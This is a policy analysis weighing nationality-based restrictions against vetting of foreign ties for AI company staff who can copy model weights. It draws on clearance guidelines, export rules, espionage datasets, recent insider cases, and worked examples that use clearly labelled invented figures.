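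The narrowest nationality-based restriction closes only a few roles, such as those that allow someone to copy raw weights or disable a model's safeguards. It can be worthwhile even if it reduces the risk only slightly. Suppose, using invented figures, that losing a leading model would do $10 billion of damage and that closing 20 roles to Chinese nationals cuts the yearly chance of that loss by 0.2 percentage points. The rule would then be worth $20 million a year, or $1 million per role. A company could probably fill the roles with other people for less than that.

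Access controls already work best on model weights, while ideas are far more exposed. Toner notes that someone could steal a valuable idea from an internal messaging system. Hundreds of researchers may know that idea, and closing 20 roles by nationality does nothing about the rest of them. A restriction limited to those roles therefore adds protection where nationality-neutral controls are strongest, while one that protects ideas has to exclude many more people.

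As a compromise, a company could keep nationals of certain states off particular projects, such as work on a new training method, while letting them carry on with everything else. To protect the method, the company would also have to stop the project's members from discussing it with the rest of the staff. It would lose whatever the excluded researchers would have contributed to the project.

A restriction could instead last only until controls improve. This fits the fourth premise best, but it requires a test for when to end the restriction. For example, it could end once outside specialists, working with a cooperating employee, have tried and failed to get the weights out. Without such a test, the restriction could easily become permanent, because officials are more likely to be blamed for a theft after lifting it than for leaving it in place. Even with a test, better controls would end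 the case for restricting access to weights sooner than the case for restricting access to ideas.

Every version also needs a list of countries. A rule about Chinese nationals would not have covered Abdulrahman Alfozan, the Saudi engineer accused of bugging OpenAI. CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* reports that prosecutors allege a Saudi military official bought the plane tickets on which Alfozan's wife and infant son left for Saudi Arabia. A longer list would miss fewer such cases but exclude more harmless people.

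### The comparison with security clearances

Under Executive Order 12968 of 1995, US government agencies normally give access to classified information only to US citizens who have passed an investigation. Supporters of nationality-based restrictions can reasonably argue that a company should guard a model of great military value at least as carefully as the navy guards a classified radar.

Clearances also show that a citizenship rule can work alongside individual checks. Investigators ask whether an applicant's relatives abroad could expose the applicant to pressure. A naturalised American with parents in Chengdu meets the citizenship requirement but may still be refused because of them. A proposal in Just Security would instead borrow the vetting without the citizenship rule.

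The comparison fails in several ways. The clearance rule excludes Canadian citizens as well as Chinese ones, so it cannot be based mainly on which states threaten people's families. The government can search records that a company cannot see, and can prosecute people who disclose classified information. Most of what AI companies want to protect is not classified, and researchers who change jobs carry much of it to competitors in their heads. If Gladstone's source is roughly right about how many researchers are foreign-born, the navy can also fill its posts with citizens more easily than AI companies can, though some foreign-born researchers will have become citizens.

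The rule's exceptions for people with rare expertise are least useful in the cases that matter here. Under the 1995 order, a non-citizen can see nothing more sensitive than the United States would release to that person's own country. This can allow a Canadian far more access than a Chinese citizen, who could see almost nothing. Harris and Harris's proposal to expand Limited Access Authorization would therefore do little for Chinese researchers unless the government also changed that limit. The United States was more flexible in wartime. In 1942, Enrico Fermi led the team that built the first nuclear reactor while he was still an Italian citizen.

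### Whether a state would turn to someone else

If a company closes its sensitive jobs to Chinese citizens, Chinese intelligence officers can approach other employees instead. Supporters of restrictions reply that those employees are harder to pressure, and that a failed approach may expose the operation.

Invented figures can illustrate how strong this reply can be. Suppose an officer approaches employees one at a time until someone either gives in or reports it. Among employees with close family under the state's control, 30 per cent give in, 10 per cent report the approach, and the rest refuse but say nothing. If there are enough of them to approach, the officer eventually succeeds 75 per cent of the time (0.30 ÷ 0.40). Among everyone else, 3 per cent give in, perhaps for money, and 50 per cent report it, so the officer succeeds only about 6 per cent of the time (0.03 ÷ 0.53). Forcing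 the state to turn to other people would therefore be a large gain, even though it could still find someone.

But the gain depends on removing nearly everyone the state can easily pressure. Suppose the company bars Chinese citizens and keeps five naturalised Americans whose parents live in China. If the officer starts with those five, the chance of success is still about 70 per cent. If only one of the five remained, it would be about a third. Harris and Harris's sources describe pressure on US citizens with family in China, so anyone who relies on their account has to expect officers to approach those citizens next.

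## The middle position: vetting each person's foreign ties

A security team that asked every engineer about family abroad would identify naturalised Americans with relatives overseas, whom a rule excluding Chinese citizens would miss. The team might also clear a Chinese citizen whose whole family has emigrated. Supporters of ties-based vetting want both results, and they treat citizenship as one fact among several.

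Khawam and Schnabel's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, published by Just Security in July 2026, is the main statement of this position for AI companies. Khawam was a State Department lawyer for more than a decade and advised on export controls there, according to Just Security's *Joe Khawam* profile. The article is mainly about export law, especially the risk that a foreign employee will get controlled information from an unreleased model, and it deals with coercion only indirectly.

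Defence contractors and chipmakers have handled this kind of problem for decades with technology control plans, written procedures for who may access controlled technology and on what conditions. The Commerce Department looks for six elements in a plan: management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation. Khawam and Schnabel would adapt the information security element to AI by having companies log employees' prompts and the model's outputs, since a model generates new information on demand and logs in other industries record only who opened a stored file. Their vetting scheme would serve as the personnel screening element.

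### Who gets how much scrutiny

Most employees would only have their legal status checked and their names compared against government lists, which is cheap and barely intrusive. This does almost nothing against coercion, because an engineer who is being threatened but has a clean record won't be on any list.

A researcher's father in Chengdu would first matter at the level for people who query unreleased models or test them for dangerous knowledge, because that level includes a review of foreign contacts.

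For the few people who could move raw weights or disable safeguards, Khawam and Schnabel suggest adapting the government's clearance guidelines, with a detailed questionnaire and continuous vetting after hiring. Continuous vetting matters for coercion because a state can gain leverage over someone years after they start work, such as when they marry or when the police arrest their brother.

The scheme follows the government's practice of grading jobs by the damage the holder could do. It protects model weights much better than research ideas, as does a nationality rule for a few roles. A researcher who knows how the company trains its best model but can't access the weights might get only a contacts review, or even just the list check.

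### The arms-export rule behind the contacts review

Khawam and Schnabel take the contacts review from an exemption in section 126.18 of the American arms-export regulations. The exemption covers foreign companies that lawfully receive unclassified American defence technology and want to share it with employees of another nationality, such as an Iranian engineer at a British aerospace firm. An American AI company could copy the review but could not use the exemption for its own foreign staff.

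The full text of eCFR's *Exemptions regarding intra-company, intra-organization, and intra-governmental transfers* gives a foreign company two ways to qualify. It can rely on a security clearance from its own government, or it can screen employees for "substantive contacts" with restricted countries and have them sign a non-disclosure agreement. These contacts include traveling to such a country, having business ties or keeping a home there, drawing a salary from it and showing continued allegiance to it. The company must keep its screening records for five years.

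Nationality alone doesn't bar anyone, but this protects employees less than it seems to. If an employee has substantive contacts with people from certain listed countries, including China, the company must presume a risk of diversion unless the State Department decides otherwise. Recent contact with "nationals" of a restricted country can count, wherever those nationals live. Read literally, that covers a Texan who has lunch every day with a Chinese teammate, and nearly everyone else at a large AI company. DDTC, the State Department office that administers the regulations, has called substantive contact a discretionary standard and told companies to ask for a ruling only as a last resort, so in practice the reviewer's judgement decides most cases.

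The State Department had good reasons for adopting the rule, but they are not evidence that screening for contacts catches more diverted technology than screening for nationality did. According to *New ITAR Exemption for Dual and Third Country National Employees* (2011), a briefing by the law firm Akin Gump, the earlier rules effectively forced foreign companies to collect their employees' nationalities and countries of birth. The department cited the administrative burden and conflicts with foreign human rights laws.

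Nationality also remained part of the rule. The Department of State's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2011) presented the new policy as a way to help companies that could not implement an existing exemption. Under the current text, contact screening is still the fallback for companies whose domestic law prevents them from using a separate exemption based on nationality. That exemption lets employees skip the contacts review if they are nationals only of NATO or EU countries, Australia, Japan, New Zealand or Switzerland. A German engineer whose wife's parents live in Shanghai could qualify for it.

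### What counts for and against a person

For the most sensitive jobs, the model is the Security Executive Agent's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), usually called SEAD-4. Federal agencies use it to decide who may see classified information or hold a sensitive post. It has 13 guidelines, on matters from debt to drug use, and officials weigh them together under what they call the whole-person concept. Guideline B, on foreign influence, deals most directly with coercion.

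Under Guideline B, a foreign relative, friend or business contact counts against an applicant if the contact creates a heightened risk of pressure or exploitation. So does living with someone who creates such a risk, whatever that person's citizenship. Substantial property abroad and failing to disclose a foreign association can also count. Officials also consider the country, including whether it is known to target Americans for secrets, so a mother in Chengdu would raise much more concern than a mother in Toronto.

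Several things can outweigh these concerns. An official may decide that the relative's position and country make it unlikely that the applicant will have to choose between the relative and the United States. Casual and infrequent contact raises little concern. Deep and longstanding ties to the United States count in the applicant's favor, and so does having promptly reported any contact, request or threat from abroad.

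The treatment of reporting is one of the more useful parts for an AI company. Signs that a foreign country is trying to make someone vulnerable count against that person, even if they did nothing to invite the attention. But an employee who promptly reports the approach gets credit for doing so. A company that adopted the first rule without the second would punish people for coming forward.

Guideline C, on foreign preference, concerns whether an applicant has acted as though they favour another country over the United States. Dual citizenship alone does not disqualify an applicant, but hiding a foreign passport or taking a job with a foreign government can. Offering to give up the foreign citizenship can help. Khawam and Schnabel include foreign preference among the factors for companies to weigh, but it is awkward to apply to company staff, since a Canadian employee naturally holds a Canadian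 passport and may vote in Canadian elections. The guideline also has little to do with coercion, because someone who hands over secrets to keep a parent out of prison need not prefer the government making the threat.

US officials who decide on access to classified information now focus somewhat less on nationality and more on risk. An earlier version of their guidelines, the *Adjudicative Guidelines for Determining Eligibility for Access to Classified Information*, allowed a concern to arise simply because close relatives were not US citizens. Under the 2017 guidelines, officials consider what risk the contact with relatives creates. They may not discriminate by national origin, but they must resolve any doubt "in favor of the national security". This requirement matters a great deal for people with family in China, because it is hard to remove doubt about what the Chinese state might do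 to them.

### How clearance cases turn out

Individual decisions show that someone can be denied a clearance because of family abroad, without any sign of disloyalty. In February 2026, an administrative judge at the Defense Department's hearings office found no disqualifying foreign preference but still held that the applicant had not overcome the concerns about foreign influence (Foreman, 2026, *ISCR Case No. 24-02253*). Another judge in the same office denied a clearance on foreign influence alone (Coacher, 2022).

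Other applicants succeed. The Department of Defense (2019) granted a clearance after alleging foreign influence, foreign preference and troubling outside activities. It also approved access to sensitive information for an applicant whose case concerned foreign influence involving Afghanistan (Department of Defense, 2017). So the guidelines are not a de facto ban on people with relatives in dangerous places.

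Four decisions can't establish how often people are denied or lose a clearance over foreign influence, or whether applicants with family in China do worse than those with family in India. They are also an unusual sample, because a judge hears a case only after the department has objected and the applicant has contested the objection. That leaves out everyone who was cleared without an objection and everyone who gave up.

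### The government's offer to help

Companies can't see intelligence files, so they would struggle to carry out the top level of this scheme by themselves. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump issued on 5 June, offers a partial answer. It gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the director of the National Security Agency 120 days to develop partnerships with willing companies to secure the most advanced AI. These partnerships may include "assisting with personnel vetting", sharing threat intelligence and staging joint attacks to test AI systems. Taking part is voluntary, as Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* points out.

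The 120 days ended on 3 October 2026. There is no known public report of the government helping an AI company vet its staff under the memorandum. This is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, since both sides would have reasons to keep such work quiet. At the end of November, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, were still urging Washington to treat the security of these companies as a national responsibility rather than a private business decision.

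The companies have started vetting staff without waiting for the federal government. Constantin reports that Anthropic has hired people from the intelligence agencies for "internal risk" roles that monitor its own staff. Anthropic warned in its stock market filing that state-backed actors could pressure employees after they join. The company says it carries out strict personnel vetting, but that could mean anything from a criminal record check to questions about relatives abroad.

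Khawam and Schnabel suggest that government agencies could keep the sensitive intelligence and send companies only a recommendation, which would also reduce friction with California's background-check law. But an engineer whom a company turns away on a secret recommendation might get none of the protections available to a clearance applicant, who can receive a statement of reasons, a hearing and a written decision. The memorandum creates no right to them.

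Staffing also limits vetting. Sternstein (2026) reports in *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors' China ties* that the Pentagon is turning to AI to screen the researchers it funds. Experts warned that the software's mistakes about the nature of research partnerships could hide real espionage unless people make the final judgement. An AI company has far fewer people to check closely, but their cases are likely to need the most judgement.

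### Two engineers in the same job

Suppose two engineers apply for a job that involves copying raw model weights between data centres. Lin is a naturalised US citizen. Her parents and brother live in Chengdu, and she phones them every week and visits every year. Zhou is a Chinese citizen on a work visa. His parents moved to Vancouver long ago, he has no other close family, and he has not been back to China for eight years.

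| Rule | Lin | Zhou |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral: everyone needs a colleague's approval to copy weights | gets the job, with the usual controls | gets the job, with the usual controls |
| Nationality-based: no Chinese citizens in this job | gets the job | barred |
| Ties-based: a full review of foreign influence for every applicant | probably refused, or accepted on conditions | probably accepted |

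The neutral rule relies entirely on the colleague to check what Lin is doing. The nationality rule treats the wrong one of the two as the greater risk, at least as far as family is concerned.

Ties-based vetting does better, but its results are less clear-cut than the table suggests. Lin's decades in America count in her favour, and a reviewer might accept her if they thought the Chinese authorities were unlikely to connect her parents with her work. Zhou still depends on a Chinese consulate to renew his passport. If he keeps in touch with old classmates in Shanghai, a company that copied section 126.18 closely would have to presume that he is a risk.

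The law can also override the result. Even if Zhou passes the review, he may need an export licence for some of the work, and Khawam and Schnabel accept that companies may have to keep Chinese nationals out of certain weapons-related tests. Lin is a citizen, so she needs no licence, and if the company vets only foreign employees, nobody would ask about her parents. To deal with coercion, a company would have to extend the vetting to citizens and permanent residents in the same jobs.

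### Same questions, different results

If a company asks everyone in a role the same questions about their foreign ties, the procedure is neutral about the employee's own nationality but not about the countries they have ties to. A reviewer has to treat ties to Chengdu differently from ties to Toronto, or the answers would be useless for finding people a state could threaten.

The burden will therefore fall mostly on people from a few places. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company reviews 1,000 employees for close family in China. Of the 150 employees born there, 120 have such relatives, as do 17 of the other 850, mostly through marriage. The review flags 137 people, about 88 per cent of whom were born in China, compared with 15 per cent of all those reviewed. Henderson (2019), writing for a commercial clearance-advice service, observes the same tendency in government vetting, where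 the foreign-influence guideline particularly affects naturalised citizens and the children of immigrants.

Ties-based vetting still differs from a rule based on birthplace, because the review clears 30 people whom that rule would exclude and finds 17 whom it would miss. Each of the 137 can also argue that their situation is less dangerous than it looks. Someone who thinks a measure is neutral only if it affects all groups about equally will reject ties-based vetting anyway. Whether unequal results are unfair when the questions are relevant is a separate moral issue.

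The practical difference between the two approaches depends on what the company does after it flags someone. If it refuses all 137, it excludes four-fifths of its Chinese-born staff in those roles. If it only uses the answers to pair approvers with different ties, it may not have to exclude anyone.

### Finding a tie and predicting a choice

The most serious objection is that vetting can reveal whose parents live in Chengdu but not who would betray an employer to protect them. The Security Executive Agent's guidelines acknowledge that there is "no positive test for allegiance". Even a perfect test of allegiance would not be enough to predict who would give in to coercion, because the threat is meant to work on loyal people. Deep American roots may show which country Lin would choose in a war, but they are much weaker evidence of what she would do if a policeman phoned from her parents' flat.

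Suppose 30 per cent of the 137 flagged employees would give in under pressure. Refusing all of them would keep out about 41 people who would have handed over secrets and 96 who would not. No question on the form separates the two groups, and nobody in either has done anything wrong.

Supporters can reply that the company only has to avoid giving its most dangerous access to people whom a state could easily pressure, and doesn't have to predict what any of them would choose. This is a fair answer for a handful of jobs, but it becomes weaker as the number of jobs grows, because the company turns away more people who would have resisted. The reply also gives up part of the position's appeal, since the company would be judging people more by their relatives' circumstances than by their own conduct.

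Vetting also depends on honest answers. A company can't inspect household records in Chengdu, and an employee who is already under pressure has the strongest reason to lie. Even a loyal engineer may stop mentioning a brother if mentioning him could cost her the job. Under the clearance guidelines, deliberate concealment counts heavily against an applicant, which deters some lying. But an honest applicant can still lose the job to someone who left a brother off the form.

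The answers could also be stolen. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had taken background-investigation records on 21.5 million people from the federal Office of Personnel Management, and American officials blamed China. An intelligence service that stole a company's vetting files would learn which engineers can access the weights and where their parents live. The company could delete the questionnaire and keep only the reviewer's decision, but it would then have trouble noticing when an employee's circumstances change.

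## How well nationality predicts who will be coerced

Any measure that takes account of a person's country, whether it bars them or only asks about their parents, relies on the prediction that people from some countries are more likely to be targets of coercion than people from others. Testing this properly would require records on thousands of employees with access to valuable secrets, showing their citizenship, where their relatives live and whether a state ever threatened them. Nobody has published such records. The public data mostly cover people caught spying, few of whom acted under threat.

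Coercion could also be much more common among people of one nationality and still affect few of them. Chinese citizens might be ten times as likely as their colleagues to face coercion in a given year, while 99 in 100 of them face none. In that case, a company could use nationality to see where its risk is concentrated, but a restriction based on nationality would exclude 99 people who faced no coercion that year for every one who did.

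### Why Americans have spied since 1947

The Defense Department's personnel security research centre keeps a database of Americans who spied against the United States. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) uses it to compare 209 people, grouped by when they began spying. Most were convicted, but the database also includes people who defected, died or pleaded guilty to a lesser offence, if there was clear evidence that they had spied. Coders worked mainly from press reports and books, and chose one main motive for each person.

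| | Began 1947–79 | Began 1980–89 | Began 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 68 | 74 | 67 |
| Main motive: money | 30 | 47 | 25 |
| Main motive: divided loyalties | 15 | 13 | 24 |
| Main motive: disgruntlement | 12 | 5 | 10 |
| Main motive: pleasing a friend, relative or handler | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Main motive: coercion | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Main motive: thrills or recognition | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Coercion played any part | 7 | 2 | 2 |
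| Naturalised citizens | 15 | 12 | 23 |
| Known to have foreign relatives | 36 | 18 | 31 |

Coercion was the main motive for 5 of the 209, and all 5 began before 1980. It played some part for 11, or about 5 per cent. Herbig gives two reasons for the decline. After the Berlin Wall fell, communist governments in Eastern Europe could no longer threaten the relatives of people in the West. And as Americans came to accept homosexuality, the threat to expose someone as gay lost its force. Some of the 11 cases may therefore have had nothing to do with family abroad.

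The first reason doesn't apply to China, whose government can still reach its citizens' relatives and has recently tightened its control over who may leave. But the most recent group includes several people who spied for China, and coercion was not the main motive for anyone in the group. This is moderately good evidence that China has mostly used other methods on the American citizens who were later caught.

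The database is much weaker evidence about the people a nationality rule would exclude, because it leaves out foreign nationals. Yu Xin Kang, a Chinese citizen, went to prison for carrying secrets from New Orleans to Beijing for a spy, Tai Shen Kuo. The 209 people in the database include Kuo, a naturalised American, but not Kang. A ban on foreign citizens would have stopped none of the 209, but that is no argument against such a ban, since the database omits everyone it would have applied to.

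The database also misses coerced people who went to the authorities instead of spying, as William Sebold did, and those who gave in and were never found out. The motives are also uncertain. Herbig warns that spies tend to justify themselves once caught, so a defendant might exaggerate a threat to win sympathy. A defendant whose parents are still within the state's reach might instead keep quiet about a threat.

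The figures on foreign ties give more support to restrictions. Naturalised citizens made up 34 per cent of the people who began spying after 1990, but never more than about 7 per cent of the US population in that period. Of the 23 naturalised spies, 22 had relatives abroad, so the effect of foreign birth cannot be separated from the effect of having family abroad in these data. Of the 44 native-born spies in the same group, 9 had foreign relatives and 19 had foreign business or professional connections, which a rule based on birthplace would ignore. An earlier edition of the research also found a native-born majority, of 65 per cent, according to a summary by the Federation of American Scientists (2008).

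Divided loyalties were a motive for 17 of those 23 naturalised spies, compared with 13 of the 44 born in the United States. Foreign ties therefore seem to predict willing spying, at least among people who get caught. A company might reasonably worry about that, but willing spying is a different concern from coercion. It also casts suspicion on the employee's own loyalty, which supporters of restrictions often say they don't question.

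### Spies by country of birth

*Espionage, Espionage-Related Crimes, and Immigration* (Nowrasteh, 2021) lists 1,485 people, foreigners as well as Americans, identified as having spied on American soil between 1990 and 2019. Of these, 890 were born abroad, 583 in the United States and 12 in unknown places. Nowrasteh wrote the study for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that favours immigration.

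People born in China accounted for 184 of the total. Nowrasteh estimated that a China-born person in the United States had about a 1 in 404,000 chance each year of being identified as a spy, about 32 times the 1 in 13.1 million chance for someone born in America. A rule limited to China would not cover people born in Iran, whose rate was more than three times that of people born in China.

Over half of the 1,485 had broken the arms-export law, and many of those had simply smuggled weapons. In 281 cases the buyers were in Mexico and were probably drug cartels or other criminals. Excluding the arms-export cases leaves 670 people, 121 of them born in China, and raises the ratio of the China-born rate to the American-born rate from 32 to about 42.

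Neither ratio compares people doing the same job. Most Americans never handle a secret that a foreign government would want, while immigrants from China are unusually likely to work in science and engineering. As a hypothetical example, if one in five China-born residents and one in fifty native-born Americans had access to valuable technology, the ratio of 42 would fall to about 4 among people with access. Nowrasteh also counted temporary visitors in the foreign populations, which instead understates the ratio, since a tourist adds to the population but has little chance to spy.

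It is easier to judge how many spies a rule would cover, because the study also lists who spied for which country. China was the main beneficiary for 276 people, of whom 171 (62 per cent) were born there, 65 in the United States and 20 in Taiwan. A rule based on birth in China would have missed more than a third of them. The share varies widely with the target. With the arms-export cases removed, 79 of the 109 people who spied for China against private organisations (72 per cent) were born in China, compared with half of the 66 who spied for China against the American government. AI companies are more like the private organisations, since the government hires mostly citizens for secret work and companies don't.

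These percentages probably overstate how useful birthplace is, because Nowrasteh assumed that foreign-born spies were working for their home country unless there was evidence otherwise. A China-born engineer who stole a design for unknown reasons would count as a spy for China.

Ancestry seems to predict very little. Only eight of the ethnic Chinese spies were born outside China, five of them in the United States. Native-born Americans of Chinese descent made up a slightly smaller share of native-born spies than of the population. These data don't support treating an engineer from California as a risk because her grandparents came from Guangdong.

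Nowrasteh warns that the people in the database may not resemble spies in general. Investigators find more spies in the communities where they look, and prosecutors may overlook those working for friendly countries such as Israel or France. Of the 184 China-born spies, 17 came to light from 1990 to 2003 and 167 from 2004 to 2019. China may have spied more in the later years, but American investigators also looked harder. The study also records crimes but not pressure, so it doesn't show how many of the 184 acted because of a threat.

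Nowrasteh concludes that the danger justifies keeping out people who pose a specific threat, but not banning immigration from China. Nowrasteh is weighing the costs to a whole country, so a company deciding who may copy model weights could reach a different conclusion from the same data.

### Bias in who gets prosecuted

If officials suspect Chinese scientists too readily, a count of accused spies will partly reflect that suspicion. In *Prosecuting Chinese “Spies”*, Kim (2018) looked for signs of this in a random sample of 136 cases against 187 defendants under the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, which covers theft of trade secrets. Court records rarely give a defendant's race, so Kim inferred it from names. People with Chinese names made up 17 per cent of defendants from 1997 to 2009 and 52 per cent afterwards.

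A later, larger study, Kim (2021), *Racial Disparities in Economic Espionage Act Prosecutions*, covered all 190 available cases from 1996 to 2020. Of the 276 defendants, 104 had Chinese names. The Committee of 100, a Chinese American organisation that campaigns against racial profiling, jointly led the research. Among defendants with Asian names, 26 per cent were either never convicted or admitted only to lesser offences such as making false statements, compared with 11 per cent of those with Western names. Courts also denied bail to defendants of Asian descent five times as often.

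In one case Kim describes, the FBI arrested Xiaoxing Xi, a physicist at Temple University and a naturalised American, on suspicion of emailing secret blueprints to China. The blueprints he had sent showed a different device, whose design was public, and prosecutors dropped all the charges.

If prosecutors charged Asian defendants on weaker evidence, we would expect a gap like the one between 26 and 11 per cent. Kim's 2018 article suggests that prosecutors may unconsciously read ambiguous evidence as proof when it fits their picture of a spy. But it also offers explanations that don't involve bias. Prosecutors may charge people early because they fear a suspect will flee to a country that won't extradite them, and they may have good reason to concentrate on theft for China. Kim could not rule out that Chinese Americans had become more likely to commit the crime, and a dropped case doesn't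 prove that the defendant was innocent.

Weak charges alone don't account for most of the disparity. Removing defendants not proved guilty of a serious offence would leave about 77 of the 104 with Chinese names, if the 26 per cent rate applied to all of them, and about 122 of the 137 with Western names. The Chinese-named share of the two groups combined would fall only from 43 to 39 per cent. Bias in choosing whom to investigate could have a far larger effect, but these data cannot measure it because they leave out thieves whom nobody investigated.

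Kim's article inspired *Red Scare?* (Fang and Li, 2021), which studied ethnic prejudice in the same kind of prosecution and found a similar pattern. According to Stanford SCCEI's *Racial Profiling under the Economic Espionage Act*, a research summary, defendants of Chinese heritage faced more counts on average but were more likely to win dismissal or acquittal. The share prices of the companies allegedly stolen from also reacted much less when the accused was of Chinese descent. Investors may have thought those thefts less damaging, or the accusations less likely to be true.

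Mulvenon, in *Economic Espionage and Trade Secret Theft Cases in the US*, criticises Kim's methods and argues that nationality, not ethnicity, is the key variable in technology theft linked to China. This fits Nowrasteh's figures on ancestry and would support a rule based on citizenship over one based on descent. But Chinese citizens also tend to have parents and professional contacts in China. To show that citizenship itself matters, someone would have to compare Chinese citizens whose families have left China with naturalised Americans whose families are still there, and none of these studies makes that comparison.

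The datasets also overlap. Nowrasteh drew some of the commercial cases from Kim's earlier article and from a list of prosecutions that Kim had also used. Any bias in whom the Justice Department charged therefore affects both datasets, so the over-representation of people of Chinese origin in both is weaker evidence than two independent findings would be.

### Three cases from AI companies

Too few insider cases at AI companies have become public to calculate a rate, but they involve the kind of employer this report is about. No one has alleged coercion in any of the three best-known cases.

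Linwei Ding's case has gone furthest. Early in 2026 a jury found the former Google engineer guilty of stealing AI trade secrets and of economic espionage, which requires an intent to benefit a foreign government or its agents. On 20 August a federal judge overturned part of the conviction, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that the judge acquitted Ding of espionage but upheld the theft conviction. The evidence showed an "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" theft, which was not enough to prove that he had deliberately colluded with the Chinese government.

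The American government still treats the case as a matter of national security. In October it sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to Ding (Hess 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). Ding was by then appealing the rest of his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. So far, a court has upheld a finding that he stole secrets but rejected the charge that he did it for a state.

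Xuechen Li's case began as a dispute between two American companies. In August 2025 Elon Musk's xAI sued Li, a former engineer, alleging that he had copied confidential files about its Grok model before leaving for a job at OpenAI. The following month a federal judge temporarily barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI. Such an order protects the company while the case proceeds and does not establish that Li stole anything. In the lawsuit, xAI did not accuse any foreign government of involvement.

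Abdulrahman Alfozan, the Saudi engineer accused of bugging OpenAI, is the only one of the three whose case involves reported contact with foreign officials. According to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI staff found an encrypted recorder on 30 September 2026, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room, where it had been for about two days. Cameras had filmed Alfozan on several dates near the room, where he was not authorized to attend meetings. The FBI arrested him on 9 October on a charge of intercepting, or trying to intercept, oral communications.

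ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026) describes the memo in which prosecutors asked a court to keep Alfozan in custody. They say a member of the Saudi royal family messaged him throughout 2025 and 2026, told him Saudi Arabia needed him more than the United States did, and repeatedly tried to recruit him for a Saudi AI project. Alfozan allegedly replied that he would not leave OpenAI until his stock vested. Investigators also found a note headed "Riyadh tasks", which included finding a flat and a job for his wife.

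All this looks like an attractive offer with an appeal to patriotism. According to CBS News, a Saudi military official allegedly bought tickets for Alfozan's wife and son. This might suggest that the state wanted them within reach, but the tickets could equally have been a favour. Prosecutors have not alleged a threat, though they warned that more serious charges could follow. On 19 October Alfozan was awaiting a decision on whether he would stay in custody until trial. *OpenAI employee and Saudi suspect 'came to the US with a dream'* (Combs, 2026) gives his lawyer's account in its headline.

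A rule limited to Chinese citizens would have covered Ding, whom prosecutors identified as a Chinese national. A rule covering all foreign citizens except permanent residents would have missed him if he had that status. Neither rule would have covered Alfozan, a Saudi citizen with permanent residency. Either would have applied to Li only if he held the relevant citizenship, and both are poorly suited to stopping an engineer from taking files from one American company to another. A contacts review might have picked up Alfozan's messages with the royal family if he had disclosed them.

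### A worked example

Nobody knows the real rates, so this example uses invented ones to show what would follow from them. An AI lab has 1,000 employees, 200 of them citizens of a hostile state, S. Each year S tries to coerce 1 per cent of its own citizens at the lab and 0.1 per cent of the other 800 employees. That makes 2 attempts a year on its citizens and 0.8 on the others, or 2.8 in total.

If the lab excludes all 200 citizens of S, it removes 2 of the 2.8 attempts, a reduction of 71 per cent. It also loses 198 people whom S would not have targeted that year. Over ten years at the same rate, S would target about 19 of the 200 at least once, and the other 181 would have lost their jobs although S would not have targeted them in that time.

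The lab can use controls that apply to everyone, either instead or in addition. The table shows how many attempts succeed each year, assuming for simplicity that only the controls stop them.

| | No controls | Controls stop half | Controls stop 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody excluded | 2.8 | 1.4 | 0.14 |
| 200 citizens of S excluded | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| 200 excluded, and S doubles its effort on the other 800 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.08 |

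If S doesn't react, excluding the 200 cuts successful operations by 71 per cent whatever controls the lab has, but the number prevented depends on those controls. Exclusion prevents two successful operations a year with no controls, one a year with controls that stop half of attempts, and only one every ten years with controls that stop 95 per cent. The lab loses the same 200 people in each case. If it had to choose a single measure, controls would do better than exclusion as long as they stopped more than 71 per cent of attempts.

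The general formula is:

successes per year = (N<sub>S</sub> × r<sub>S</sub> + N<sub>O</sub> × r<sub>O</sub> × m) × (1 − c)

Here N<sub>S</sub> is the number of employees who are citizens of S, and N<sub>O</sub> is the number who are not. r<sub>S</sub> and r<sub>O</sub> are the yearly rates at which S tries to coerce each group, and c is the share of attempts that controls stop. m is the factor by which S increases its effort on the other employees, with 1 meaning no change. Excluding the citizens of S makes the first term zero.

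The benefit of exclusion depends heavily on the ratio between the two rates, which is 10 in the example. With a ratio of 4, excluding the same 200 people would remove 50 per cent of the attempts. With a ratio of 42, as in Nowrasteh's data without the arms-export cases, it would remove 91 per cent. Even this wide range comes from a ratio for identified spies, which may be far from the ratio for people under threat.

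The 0.1 per cent rate for the other 800 is also an average, and the risk could vary widely among them. If 40 of them were naturalised citizens with parents in S, and S tried to coerce them at the same 1 per cent rate as its own citizens, they would account for 0.4 of the 0.8 remaining attempts. By checking family ties as well as passports, the lab could find half of the remaining risk among 5 per cent of the remaining staff.

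### How far a state would shift its effort

The bottom row of the table assumes that S responds to exclusion by doubling its effort on the other 800. Attempts on them rise from 0.8 to 1.6, which takes 40 per cent of the effort S used to spend on its own citizens. Exclusion still cuts the total from 2.8 to 1.6. If S redirected all of that effort, the total would stay at 2.8.

That is probably too pessimistic about exclusion, because an officer who cannot threaten someone's parents has less leverage over that person. Suppose half of the citizens of S give in when threatened, but only one in ten of the others do. With no controls, S would succeed 1.08 times a year before the exclusion and 0.16 times a year afterwards, even if it doubled its effort on the others. That is a cut of 85 per cent.

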